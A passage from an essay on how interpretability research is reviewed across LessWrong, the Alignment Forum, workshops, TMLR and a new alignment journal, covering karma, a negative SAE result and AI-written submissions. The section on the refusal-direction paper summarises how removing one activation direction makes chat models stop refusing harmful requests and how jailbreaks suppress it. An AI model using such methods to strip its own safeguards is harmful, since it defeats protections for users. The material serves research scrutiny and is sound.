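In 2021, about 50 to 100 members could post on the Alignment Forum without review. Others could submit work, and moderators promised a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if they rejected it. While a submission awaited a decision, it was public on LessWrong, where moderators could see how readers reacted. A rejected submission stayed public there, though it reached fewer readers. Members could also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum.

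LessWrong's moderators review newcomers' first contributions, and the site limits new users to one post a week and three comments a day. Rejected submissions stay visible in a separate section, so outsiders can check the moderators' decisions, something conferences rarely allow. In LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the moderators explain that their judgement is fallible and that they want other people to be able to catch their mistakes.

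Membership of the Alignment Forum is much less transparent. In 2021 a researcher complained, in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, that the moderators had refused them membership after a long and opaque process. The researcher had just finished summarizing 70 interpretability papers with a colleague. The FAQ explains that members act partly as curators, so the forum is likely to admit people only after several existing members are excited by their work. That is a sensible way to choose curators, but it probably favours newcomers whose interests resemble those of existing members.

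### What a vote means

Readers vote posts and comments up or down. A user's karma is roughly the total score of everything they have written, and it determines how much their votes count. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, is worth 1 point from a new user, 6 at 1,000 karma, 10 at 25,000 and 16 at 500,000. The front page balances a post's score against its age, so a post that gets few votes in its first days soon drops off the page.

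People usually defend weighted votes as a way to stop a rush of newcomers from swamping the site, but these votes also give established users a lot of power. *Revisiting the Karma System*, a post on the EA Forum, which uses a similar system, argues that this feeds groupthink because relatively few people decide what everyone else sees. The concern is reasonable, although equal votes from passing readers would hardly be a better guide to whether a sparse autoencoder has found a real feature.

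A more basic problem is that people vote for different reasons. One commenter on the page about vote strength uses strong votes to mean that more people should see a post, or that they want more posts like it. Others may vote for a post because they agree with its conclusion or admire the author, and a few may have checked the code. LessWrong has a separate vote for agreement with comments, which helps keep unpopular but useful criticism visible. But a post's score doesn't show how many voters examined the evidence, so a score of 100 would be weak grounds for believing a claim about a neuron.

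### How authors tell readers what to trust

Forum posts have no acceptance decision, so readers depend heavily on what authors tell them about their own work. Many posts open with an "epistemic status", a short note on how confident the author is and why. An author might write that the results come from a weekend's experiments on one small model and that nobody else has checked them. Some authors also state how many hours they spent. One researcher who reviewed *Interpretability in the Wild* on LessWrong began by saying that the review had taken about an hour and a half, but that they expected to be able to defend it.

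A title can also show that a post isn't a finished paper. Google DeepMind's interpretability team publishes its informal reports under the title *GDM Interp Progress Updates*. Authors can also label individual pieces of evidence. A 2024 post about why chat models refuse requests introduces some of its examples as "cherry-picked", a description few people would offer to a conference reviewer.

These customs give readers more information than a bare acceptance does. But they rely on the author's judgement, and an author who has misread a feature may be just as wrong about how confident to be. A modest note can also make criticism seem unfair, since the author has already admitted that the work is rough. For exploratory work, it would help readers more to know how the author selected the results, for example by describing the best four of 300 neurons, than to know how many hours the work took.

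Since March 2026, LessWrong has required authors to use a labelled block for text that a language model wrote or substantially edited. The rule exempts code, light editing, and facts or arguments that authors found with a model's help but wrote up themselves. Software rejects posts that score too high on a test for unlabelled AI text. The moderators argue that readers treat a post as the author's testimony. It is a bad sign if an author is asked why they are so sure of a claim, rereads the sentence, and finds that they aren't sure.

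This argument is especially strong for exploratory research, where readers need to know what the author looked at and what surprised them. But the rule is hard to apply. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind often dictates a draft, has a model write it up and then edits the result. He objected that the rule seemed to cover several widely read interpretability posts, including "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability". The moderators answered that the posts were fine and that the detector would not have flagged them. So much depends in practice on whether the prose sounds like a model's, which is poor evidence of whether the author stands behind it and no evidence of whether the experiments were sound.

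LessWrong has stricter rules for newcomers and AI agents. First-time writers may not use any AI-generated text. An AI agent can post only if a human has put real work into the text and vouches for it, with a narrow exception for little-known information that could greatly improve humanity's prospects.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team called the post a list of snippets that it did not consider a good fit for a paper, and one snippet still contains a reminder to add a cross-reference.

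Smith and colleagues, like much of the field, had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders. It was unclear how well the method worked, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with an autoencoder's. So they tried it on a downstream task, meaning a practical task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose.

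The team was mainly interested in unfamiliar prompts. A detector can do well in training by learning accidental patterns that don't hold in new data. The team expected that if an autoencoder had found the model's real concepts, a detector using only a few of them would be less likely to rely on such patterns.

The team used Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from other sources for the final test. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, additions meant to trick a model into complying. Four jailbreaks appeared in training, and the team kept two others for the test. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

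The standard method is a linear probe, which gives each prompt a score

score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The rival method replaced x with the autoencoder's features and let the probe use only k of them:

score = Σ wᵢfᵢ(x) + b, with at most k of the wᵢ different from zero

The team measured success by the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

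The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and more than 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the probe handled familiar prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

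Another test helped to explain this. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. On familiar prompts, the probes' scores fell by at most 0.0024. On unfamiliar prompts, they fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoder and 0.039 after the extra training. The reconstruction had apparently lost information that the probes needed for new kinds of prompt.

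The autoencoder did help the team find an accidental difference between the harmful and harmless prompts. One of the features that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Removing them also helped the linear probe, so the results may slightly understate the autoencoder's value.

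Smith and colleagues announced that they would give lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and study other subjects, such as how a model changes during training and how reasoning models think. They suggested the field had over-invested in the method, but they did not call it useless and said progress on its main flaws could bring them back. They said this experiment changed their plans only in combination with other negative results and the method's known problems. They listed several possible reasons for the failure, including that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, but could not tell which was right.

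### What the replies added

The most serious objection came from the interpretability researcher Sam Marks, who had argued with one of the authors on the social network X and copied the exchange into the comments. Marks thought the experiment tested the wrong thing, namely whether detectors generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. If they don't, even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors, and the result counts against a use of interpretability in general but is little evidence about sparse autoencoders in particular.

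One author answered that the method should help with tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggested it had failed to find the right concepts. Another replied that sparse autoencoders were best seen as one more way to find clusters in data, good for suggesting hypotheses but unlikely to reveal the model's "true" features. Marks already saw them that way, but accepted that many people had hoped for a complete and accurate breakdown of the model, and that they had good reason to change their minds. By the end, the disagreement was narrower and much clearer.

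Another reader pointed out that the linear probe had a built-in advantage. The team had defined harmful intent by human labels, while an autoencoder is supposed to find whatever concept the model uses, which might differ slightly from the human one. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse after reading part of a prompt. That seems a fairer test of whether the features describe the model.

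A third exchange concerned a smaller item in the same post. Autoencoders often produce features that are active on a large share of all text and are hard to interpret. The usual penalty adds up how often each feature is active, pᵢ, so it treats two features at 5 percent the same as one at 10 percent and one at zero. The team tried a penalty of the form

Σ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

where p₀ is a chosen frequency. With p₀ at 10 percent, the first pair costs 0.15 and the second 0.20, so training discourages very common features.

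A reader objected that these features might be parts of a real multidimensional structure, in which case breaking them up would make the description worse even if the pieces looked easier to interpret. The authors agreed this was plausible. They would have checked the idea further if they were continuing the work, but thought it was better to release it than not. Fel and colleagues have since found that separate curve features in InceptionV1 can be fragments of one such structure, which makes the objection look even stronger.

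Smith and colleagues received criticism at least as good as they could expect from a conference, and readers can see both sides of the exchange. The comments also included a caption correction and an advertisement for an unrelated project. However, no editor could make them change the post's framing in response to Marks, and a reader who skips the comments will miss the best argument against it. The moderators selected the post for LessWrong's curated list, which is emailed to more than 30,000 people, partly because it reported negative results and seemed to give them the right weight as evidence.

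### From a forum post to NeurIPS

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the post with the cherry-picked examples, later became a formal paper. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues had set out to find the circuit that makes chat models refuse harmful requests. The usual methods gave them a rough outline but little insight, so they looked for a feature instead. They found a single direction in each model's activations that controlled refusal. When they removed it, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones.

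"Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction" appeared as a forum post on 27 April 2024, as a preview of a paper. It warned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could name. Commenters discussed which parts were new. The next day the authors added a section on related work, which credited earlier researchers with the general technique and acknowledged that a 2023 paper had largely anticipated their results on causing refusals. A conference reviewer could have asked for the same correction, but it would have taken months.

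The preprint followed on 18 June, and Arditi and colleagues presented a version at an ICML workshop that summer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024), the final version, appeared in the main track of NeurIPS and reported the same main finding in 13 models. It added evidence that removing the direction did little damage to a model's other abilities, and an analysis of how one kind of jailbreak suppresses the direction. It also had two more authors, Daniel Paleka and Nina Panickssery, whom the post had thanked for conversations and review (Panickssery under the name Rimsky).

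In a later comment on the post, one of the project's supervisors wrote that the paper had more than 400 citations and that about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face had names referring to an adaptation of the technique. The supervisor also often met people who wrongly believed the paper had introduced steering vectors, the general method of changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction. The authors had issued a correction within a day, but it spread less widely than the result.

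*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* followed a post from a few months earlier that gave early results on whether sparse autoencoders improve probes. It reported that the results were "now substantially more negative". The researchers had kept finding apparent advantages for autoencoders, but these disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative. The resulting ICML paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at spotting accidental patterns in a dataset.

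Anyone who read only the first post would have come away too optimistic. The demand for baselines was right here because the researchers were claiming that one method worked better than another, though the same demand can be unhelpful for a paper describing curve detectors. Smith and colleagues cite this study as parallel evidence for their own change of plan. It is good evidence but not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both.

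### Returning to old posts

Each December, LessWrong invites its users to reconsider the previous year's posts. Users first nominate posts by voting for them, then write reviews for four weeks. According to LessWrong, two weeks of final voting follow, limited to posts with at least one review. A vote of strength n uses n(n + 1)/2 points, so votes of strength 1, 4 and 9 use 1, 10 and 45 points. Each voter has 500 points, enough to give the highest strength, 9, to only 11 posts.

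A reviewer on LessWrong can look back at what a paper led to, while conference reviewers have to guess in advance and are bad at it. The review of *Interpretability in the Wild*, for instance, could draw on the results of causal scrubbing. Exploratory work should benefit from this hindsight more than most research.

The design has some weaknesses. A post needs a review to reach the final vote, so a critical review can help an obscure post advance. Well-known authors probably have an advantage too. In the first annual review, the organisers hid authors' names on the voting page, but LessWrong later showed them, partly because voters learn who wrote a post as soon as they open it. The organisers also weight the final votes by karma, so the people who had the most influence over a post's original score have the most influence again.

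### Who gets read

LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* gives the clearest figures on how the site distributes its attention:

| Stage of the 2024 review | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written in 2024 | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 13.9% |
| Received a review and a positive total vote | 196 | 4.1% |
| Selected for the "Best of LessWrong" | 50 | 1.0% |

Only 94 people wrote reviews, and 363 voted. In LessWrong's *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review*, published while the review phase was still open, the organisers asked for more thorough reviews of the posts that had done best in the nomination vote. The figures cover every subject on the site, including many posts that nobody would want to review a year later, so they don't show how many good interpretability posts went unnoticed.

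Comment counts are similarly uneven. In an archive listing from LessWrong (2025), seven of eight posts from 19 December 2025 have no comments, including a response to research on whether models can observe their own internal states. In another LessWrong listing, a small interpretability study of why models end conversations, posted on New Year's Eve, has 8 points and no comments. A single strong vote from one of the users with the most voting power would have added more than 8 points. A forecast of AI progress posted about an hour after the study has 147 points and 34 comments. These few posts from the holiday season are weak evidence on their own.

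Alignment, a planned journal for alignment research, describes feedback on informally published work as "extremely uneven" and often without deep expert review except for the most popular pieces. In *An Alignment Journal*, its founders add that trends and hype can draw attention to the wrong work. They are promoting a rival venue and offer no measurements, but the figures from LessWrong are consistent with their criticism. A conference at least assigns reviewers to every paper that passes its initial checks.

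The same founders point out that universities treat forum criticism as informal, so experts get little credit for it. A researcher who spends two days finding a flaw in an obscure post may have nothing to put on a CV, unlike Distill's commenters on adversarial examples. Criticizing a famous post at least brings readers. This probably makes the unevenness worse, because experts have the least incentive to review the posts that most need their criticism.

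Even these critics accept that forums are extremely fast and that some work receives deep scrutiny there. The forums' openness is harder to replace. A newcomer can post a strange finding without knowing anyone at Anthropic, and a stranger can object to Google DeepMind's account of its own experiment and get an answer from the people who ran it. Getting no reply is bad for the newcomer, but the post stays public, so someone who sees the same pattern two years later can find it.

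The forums are also a good place to publish failures, although conferences sometimes publish them too. ICML accepted the negative study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which used many datasets and strong baselines. A conference would have been much less likely to accept a half-tested penalty that its inventors had no plans to develop, or a team's explanation of why it was moving to other work. Both help researchers decide what to do next, and Smith and colleagues were able to publish them together in one forum post.

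## Workshops and journals that changed the acceptance criteria

Forum authors can publish without anyone's approval, but many get no expert criticism. Several groups have kept expert reviewers but changed what they assess. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a one-day meeting held alongside a large conference, has asked authors to argue that their work helps the field. Reviewers for Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal launched in 2022, judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. The Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, asks for correctness, insight and value. A paper published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) proposes a platform on which review would never formally end.

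| Venue | Question for reviewers | Speed | Archival? | Descriptive findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | Do the authors make a convincing case that the work furthers the field? | Five weeks from deadline to decision in 2026 | No | Welcome at any stage |
| TMLR | Does the evidence support the claims, and would some readers be interested? | Aims for about nine weeks; the median for short papers in 2024 was 97 days | Yes | Acceptable if the claims stay within the evidence |
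| Alignment Journal | Is the work correct and insightful, and is it the most valuable thing for some researchers to read now? | Reviews due within four weeks under the draft plan | Yes | Desk-rejected without a formal claim about what they can establish |
| Continuous reviewing (proposed) | Does the result hold up, and what depends on it? | No final decision | No | Small and partial results welcome, but description without intervention counts as a pitfall |

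### The workshop's open question

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop met at ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026. In its call for papers for the second meeting, the workshop welcomed all submissions that "convincingly argue for why they further the field" (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). It defined furthering the field as improving people's ability to understand neural networks through their internal states. A few weeks later, it added that it took "an expansive view" of what could count. Authors could submit papers of up to four pages or up to nine.

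This suits exploratory work fairly well. "Curve Detectors" could have been a four-page paper that described one family of neurons and argued that researchers should look for similar families in other networks. It would not have needed a baseline or a hypothesis invented after the fact. The drawback is that the question favors persuasive writing. Some findings are true and important long before anyone knows how to use them, which would make them hard to argue for.

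The next call, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), invited "work at any stage", including papers under review at NeurIPS and papers that ICML had already accepted. The workshop can invite such a range because it is non-archival, so authors can get criticism there and still submit the paper to a journal. But being non-archival also makes a workshop paper less useful for a career. The founders of the Alignment journal make this complaint about workshops in general, and add that workshops are expensive to attend and filter papers poorly.

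Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that the 2025 meeting attracted more than 600 attendees. A descriptive paper may benefit more from a room full of specialists than from three written reviews.

### What AI-written papers did to the workshop

Filtering became much harder in 2026. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, program chairs Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) report that submissions rose from 143 at the first meeting to 320 at the second and 801 at the third, seven months later. Part of this increase is ordinary growth in a young field, and the chairs do not estimate how much of it AI tools caused.

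Single-author papers rose from about 9 percent of submissions in 2024 to 24 percent in 2026, and they account for a little over a quarter of the total increase in submissions. In 2024, about 6 percent of submissions came from someone who was first author on more than one paper. By 2026 the figure was 19 percent, and one person was first author on six papers.

Arditi and colleagues estimated how much of the text came from language models by splitting each paper into chunks and running them through Pangram, a commercial detector. They flagged every chunk that scored above 0.75. Pangram assesses only the style of the writing, so its scores don't show whether a model also designed or ran the experiments. A paper with sound results might score high because its author had a model polish the English.

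Over 90 percent of the spotlights, the papers picked out as especially good, had less than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-written. The amount of flagged text rose steadily from the spotlights to the rejected and desk-rejected papers, which had the most.

This gradient calls for caution because the chairs used Pangram to decide which abstracts to check for desk rejection, so the high scores among desk-rejected papers partly reflect how they were selected. Reviewers may also have marked papers down because the prose sounded like a model's. But style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the chairs are specialists in the subject and often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed or contributed.

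The chairs desk-rejected only 59 of the 801 papers. One automated screen flagged abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated, and another flagged references to papers that do not exist. One of the chairs then read every flagged paper and rejected it only if the abstract was incomprehensible or the invented references were egregious. This caution let plenty of poor papers through to reviewers, who frequently complained about the time they had to spend on them.

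Some reviewers had evidently used AI to write their reviews as well. Almost every review read as human-written in 2024, but in 2026 half had at least one chunk flagged as AI-generated, and 17 percent consisted entirely of flagged text. Heavily AI-generated papers also scored higher in AI-generated reviews, with a mean recommendation of 3.82 compared with 3.08 in human-written reviews.

That difference could arise if the two kinds of reviewer got different papers, so Arditi and colleagues also compared reviews of the same paper, using 24 AI-generated papers that had at least one review of each kind. The AI-generated reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. A reviewer who uses a model to write the report may also be less engaged and more lenient, but either way a poor paper had a better chance with an AI-generated review.

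All this is a problem for a venue that asks authors an open-ended question. Language models are good at writing fluent explanations of why something matters, which is roughly what the 2025 call asked for. A benchmark score is a crude test, but a reviewer can at least see when a paper lacks one. Honest exploratory work probably suffers too, because a reviewer who has just struggled through several incoherent papers will have less patience for a strange description of some neurons.

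The workshop handled the shortage of space better. It had room for roughly 200 posters, so it created a tier of virtual posters for papers that met its standard but didn't fit.

The chairs' main suggestion for the future is to publish authors' names on all submissions after review, including rejected ones, as ICLR already does. This might discourage people from submitting papers they haven't read. It seems likely to help, but it would also make rejection more damaging for a newcomer with an odd finding and no reputation. A commenter on the chairs' post wondered instead about separate venues for AI-assisted research. A commenter on a post from the Alignment Journal mentioned an extreme example that already exists, *Mirror*, an automated journal in which language models conduct and write up all the interpretability research.

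### Claims, evidence and some interested readers

TMLR changed the acceptance criteria more explicitly than the workshop did. Its *Acceptance Criteria* require accurate and convincing evidence for a paper's claims, and clearly explained findings that would interest some of the journal's audience. The editors treat the first requirement as more important.

The acceptance criteria omit the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel" by design. Reviewers must not reject a paper because its method is not new enough or because it does not set a benchmark record. If they are unsure whether anyone would be interested in it, they should assume that somebody would.

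The editors also point out that authors can close a gap between claims and evidence by running more experiments or by claiming less. Claiming less is very useful for exploratory work. If a reviewer doubted that a neuron detects curves in general, the authors could instead write that it responded most strongly to curves in the images they tried, and the paper would then meet the criterion without more experiments.

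TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* lists new approaches to "analysis, visualization, and understanding" among the subjects the journal wants, along with reproducibility studies. Descriptive papers can still be rejected. The editors' example of an uninteresting submission is a class report that reruns a published experiment without any generalisable insight, and an unsympathetic reviewer could see a paper that labels one more neuron in much the same way. But the authors only have to show that some researchers in their area could learn something from the paper.

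The process also gives authors more freedom to respond to reviewers than a conference does. They can revise the paper as often as they need to during the discussion. If a reviewer suspected them of showing only their best images, for example, they could add a hundred random ones, which the NeurIPS rules for replies would prevent. An action editor, whose job resembles an area chair's, recruits at least three reviewers, and the anonymous paper and its reviews become public. Reviewers do not give a score at first, so that they can keep an open mind during the discussion.

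In November 2025 TMLR announced Beyond PDF, a web-based format for submissions with interactive figures and videos. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) had already described a working internal version. The format gives interpretability researchers a way to put interactive figures through formal peer review, which they lost when Distill stopped. Authors still have to build the figures themselves, which Distill's editors came to think was the hardest part.

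TMLR leaves most judgements of importance until after acceptance. Editors can award a certification to a paper they consider outstanding, sometimes a year or more after it appeared. Conference reviewers are bad at predicting which papers will change a field, so it seems wise to ask reviewers first whether a paper is right and to judge its importance later, once it is clearer.

TMLR takes longer to reach decisions than it aims to. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a target of about nine weeks after submission, but Cho and colleagues report a median of 97 days for conference-length papers in 2024, compared with 126 days at NeurIPS. Robertson (2026), in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, examined 4,865 decisions and found a median of 45 days from the third review to the decision. The journal's guidance implies at most 35 days for this stage, and 82.5 percent of papers took longer.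 Slow and fast papers were rejected at about the same rate, around 28 percent, so the delay does not seem to have affected the outcomes.

Cho and colleagues give TMLR's acceptance rate for 2024 as 69 percent, or 51 percent if withdrawn and desk-rejected papers count as failures. TMLR has no quota of papers to reject and lets authors fix their claims during review, so one would expect a high rate even from strict reviewers.

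### Rationing submissions

TMLR has had its own flood. In a comment on the workshop chairs' post, someone involved with the journal wrote that single-author papers had increased 13-fold in one year. The journal now gives each researcher a yearly budget. The idea comes from Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*. Nihar Shah, who is also one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, noticed that most limits on submissions charge every co-author the full price of a paper, although several people share responsibility for the reviewing it requires. In Shah's basic rule, a paper with k authors costs each of them

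cost = 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

A paper uses 1 unit of a lone author's budget, 2/3 of a unit from each of two authors, or 6/11 from each of three. Each person's share falls as names are added, which is fair to real collaborations. But the total rises from 1 to 1.33 to 1.64, so adding a friend who did no work uses some of the friend's budget as well.

TMLR uses a more general version of the rule. An author can submit two papers a year if all of them are single-author, or nine if all of them have nine authors. Reviewers and action editors can submit twice as many. Desk-rejected papers also count toward the limit.

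The rule makes sense for a journal whose reviewers are volunteers. It falls hardest on independent researchers who work alone, who also most need a venue that will judge a modest finding on its evidence. Someone with six small findings a year must combine them, find collaborators, review for the journal, or publish most of them elsewhere.

### A route from TMLR to NeurIPS

TMLR also supplies the papers for a new NeurIPS track. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the 2026 conference is experimenting with making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which has published reproducibility studies for years, an official track. TMLR must first accept a study. The organisers then check only whether it fits the track, and selected papers are presented at the meeting in Sydney. They remain TMLR publications and do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

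The track accepts confirmations and partial replications as well as failures. This is valuable because a researcher who spends weeks confirming someone else's result usually has trouble publishing it. Presenting the work at NeurIPS gives them some credit.

The track requires the original work to have appeared at a top machine learning conference or in a top journal in 2025 or later, which limits its use for exploratory interpretability. Repeating an experiment from Anthropic's Circuits Updates or a LessWrong post would apparently not qualify, although those results have had the least checking. TMLR's own rules are broader and cover reproducibility studies of any "previously published results or claims", so such a study might still get into the journal but not the conference.

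### Paid reviewers and public abstracts

The Alignment Journal, which grew out of the criticism of forums, is trying to buy what volunteers do not reliably give. In one draft plan, the Alignment journal would pay each reviewer

pay = q × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for writing a reviewer abstract

Here q is 1 for an ordinary review and 2 for an excellent one, and appendices do not count as pages. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week before the four-week deadline, would earn $500 + $100 = $600. An excellent review of the same paper, two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. The founders expect to spend about $3,000 per paper on average, compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 they think a typical American research paper costs to produce.

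The founders have tried a simpler scheme on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. It offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract, or about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors afterwards. The founders suspect payment should depend on the whole conversation. They say they can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the conference's deadline.

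Paying reviewers by the page would make short reports cheap to review. At the ordinary rate, a four-page description of one circuit would cost the journal $180 per reviewer before bonuses. The founders know this might tempt editors to prefer short papers and do not mind much. They worry more about disputes over which reviews are excellent, and about editors who favour their friends. Some reviewers, including many government employees and foreign students, can't take the money, so the journal plans to let them direct it to a charity.

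The other novelty is the reviewer abstract, in which one reviewer spends one to three paragraphs telling the public about the paper's strengths, weaknesses, relation to earlier work and the readers who would benefit from it. The authors don't have to agree with every word, but they can withdraw the paper if they find the text unacceptable and the editor can't find a compromise.

This could be especially useful for exploratory findings. Readers of a striking result want to know how the authors chose their examples and what else might explain the pattern, and a specialist who has just spent days on the paper is well placed to tell them. The best objection would appear at the top of the article, whereas on a forum it may be far down in the comments. But rejected papers get no public abstract, so nobody else would learn from the reviewer's work on them.

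The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use language models freely, and it may commission a specialised AI report on each paper. Reviewers would see this report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't steer them. The journal bases its expectations partly on a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, which gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review without a score. In a survey, people rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine quality measures, especially for finding technical errors. But the reviews contained nitpicks and were weak at assessing novelty and significance, so they are more useful for judging correctness than insight.

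### Correctness, insight and value

The Alignment Journal's announcement of its editors and scope sets out three criteria. A paper must be correct and state its caveats as prominently as their seriousness requires. It must advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems. It must also be at least as worth reading now as anything else for at least a few people in the field. This last criterion is much stricter than TMLR's, and the editors say that a paper that might be useful to someone at some time belongs elsewhere.

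The editors do not strictly require novelty. A paper that translates ideas from another field or draws scattered results together can qualify, and they would like more negative results. They also write that better benchmark scores do not in general imply insight. On these criteria alone, the journal might seem right for a descriptive finding.

The first item on the list of common reasons for desk rejection is interpretability papers that describe "what was found in a model" but make no formal claim about what findings of that kind can show. This criterion would very probably have excluded the description of curve detectors and most items in Circuits Updates.

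The rule follows from the journal's aim of helping with future AI systems, which may work quite differently from today's. Models go out of date quickly, so the editors want each paper to make a claim that would still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. They apply the same standard to other fields, and also turn away benchmark papers and most tests of what models can do. Reviewers cost about $3,000 per paper, so the journal can't afford to send every submission out for review.

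A formal claim would also give reviewers more to check, as Wang et al.'s definition did for the ICLR reviewer of *Interpretability in the Wild*. The later revisions to the account of the curve detectors give some support for asking what a finding can establish, because the field might have foreseen that problem if it had first worked out what one can conclude from a neuron's responses.

Researchers often need to describe a phenomenon before they can make a formal claim about it, as Faraday did with induced currents. Interpretability researchers noticed neurons that responded to both cat faces and car fronts before anyone developed a mathematical model of superposition to try to explain them. A journal that required a formal claim could have published the model but not the observations that prompted it.

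The rule may also encourage padding. An author who has found an interesting pattern can include a definition and a small theorem that add little to the argument, and the paper will look more principled without being any more reliable. Arditi and colleagues' experience at the workshop suggests that such padding is now very easy to produce.

A lot depends on what the editors mean by "formal". Elsewhere in the announcement they accept "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". If they count such an argument as formal, some findings about a single model would pass. Nanda's work on the Othello model is a good candidate because it used one small network to test a general assumption, that features correspond to directions. *Curve Circuits* might also pass if its authors presented it as evidence that one can recover a neuron's algorithm from its weights.

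The rule seems reasonable for one small journal with a theoretical focus, as long as descriptive work can be published elsewhere. It would do harm if larger venues copied it. The journal's name may also mislead people. One commenter on *an alignment journal coming soon*, the LessWrong post about the project, thought "theoretical AI safety" would describe its scope better than "alignment".

The rule also means the journal will do little for the unreviewed forum posts its founders complained about. Many of those on interpretability report something their authors found in a model, and these posts will still go without comments.

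The question is somewhat theoretical for now because the journal started by invitation only. Submissions were to open to everyone "sometime in October" 2026, but it is unclear whether they have. The editors describe the scope as initial and have asked for proposed changes.

### A proposal for review without an end

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a disagreement that ordinary peer review did not settle. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained how small networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Stander and colleagues (2024) gave a conflicting explanation of the same behaviour. Both papers passed review and looked credible, but nobody could compare their explanations directly because their experimental methods were inconsistent with each other. Wu and colleagues (2025) brought the two explanations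 together in one framework and found that each was partly correct.

It is easy to see how this happens with activation patching, a common way to find the parts of a network that matter for a task. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, then copies the activation of one component, k, from the clean run into the corrupted run. If F measures how well the model performs, the score of the component is

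score(k) = F(corrupted run with k's clean activation) − F(corrupted run)

A high score suggests the component contributes to the behaviour, but Lan and colleagues warn that the ranking of components can change if the researcher corrupts the prompt differently or measures probabilities instead of logits. Two careful groups can therefore identify different parts of the same network as important, and a referee who sees only one of the papers is unlikely to notice the disagreement.

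Their proposal has three parts. The first is a shared platform where researchers would post and discuss results that do not fill a paper, such as failed replications, small extensions and criticisms. People already produce a lot of this material, but it is scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages, and some of it disappears. The second part is guidelines that the community would draw from these discussions and keep revising. The third is a system for tracing each claim back to the experiments, assumptions and earlier claims it rests on.

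The third part is the most original, and exploratory work could use it. After Fel and colleagues reinterpreted the curve features, every conclusion that relied on them needed to be rechecked. No venue keeps a list of such conclusions, or of those affected by corrections like the one to the post on refusal directions.

The guidelines from Lan and colleagues start with sensible examples, such as testing on random data instead of chosen examples and reporting the cases that did not work. Their list of pitfalls also includes relying only on correlations or descriptive claims without intervening on the network. This is a fair warning about causal claims, but a reviewer in a hurry could easily use it to dismiss a paper that claims only to describe.

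Lan and colleagues see this danger. They write that a new field benefits from starting out free-form, that the guidelines should set only minimal requirements, and that nobody should treat them as a checklist of correctness. But they also want the guidelines to serve as a reference for reviewers from outside interpretability, who are the most likely to apply a list mechanically.

A larger doubt is whether anyone would review the papers. Readers seem to have raised few public objections to Distill's exploratory articles, and many LessWrong posts get no comments. Lan and colleagues describe their platform as an extension of LessWrong and acknowledge that it would need active users, but they offer no payment and little formal credit. The Alignment Journal at least addresses this problem, though it doesn't aim to publish most of these papers.

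### Two papers a month

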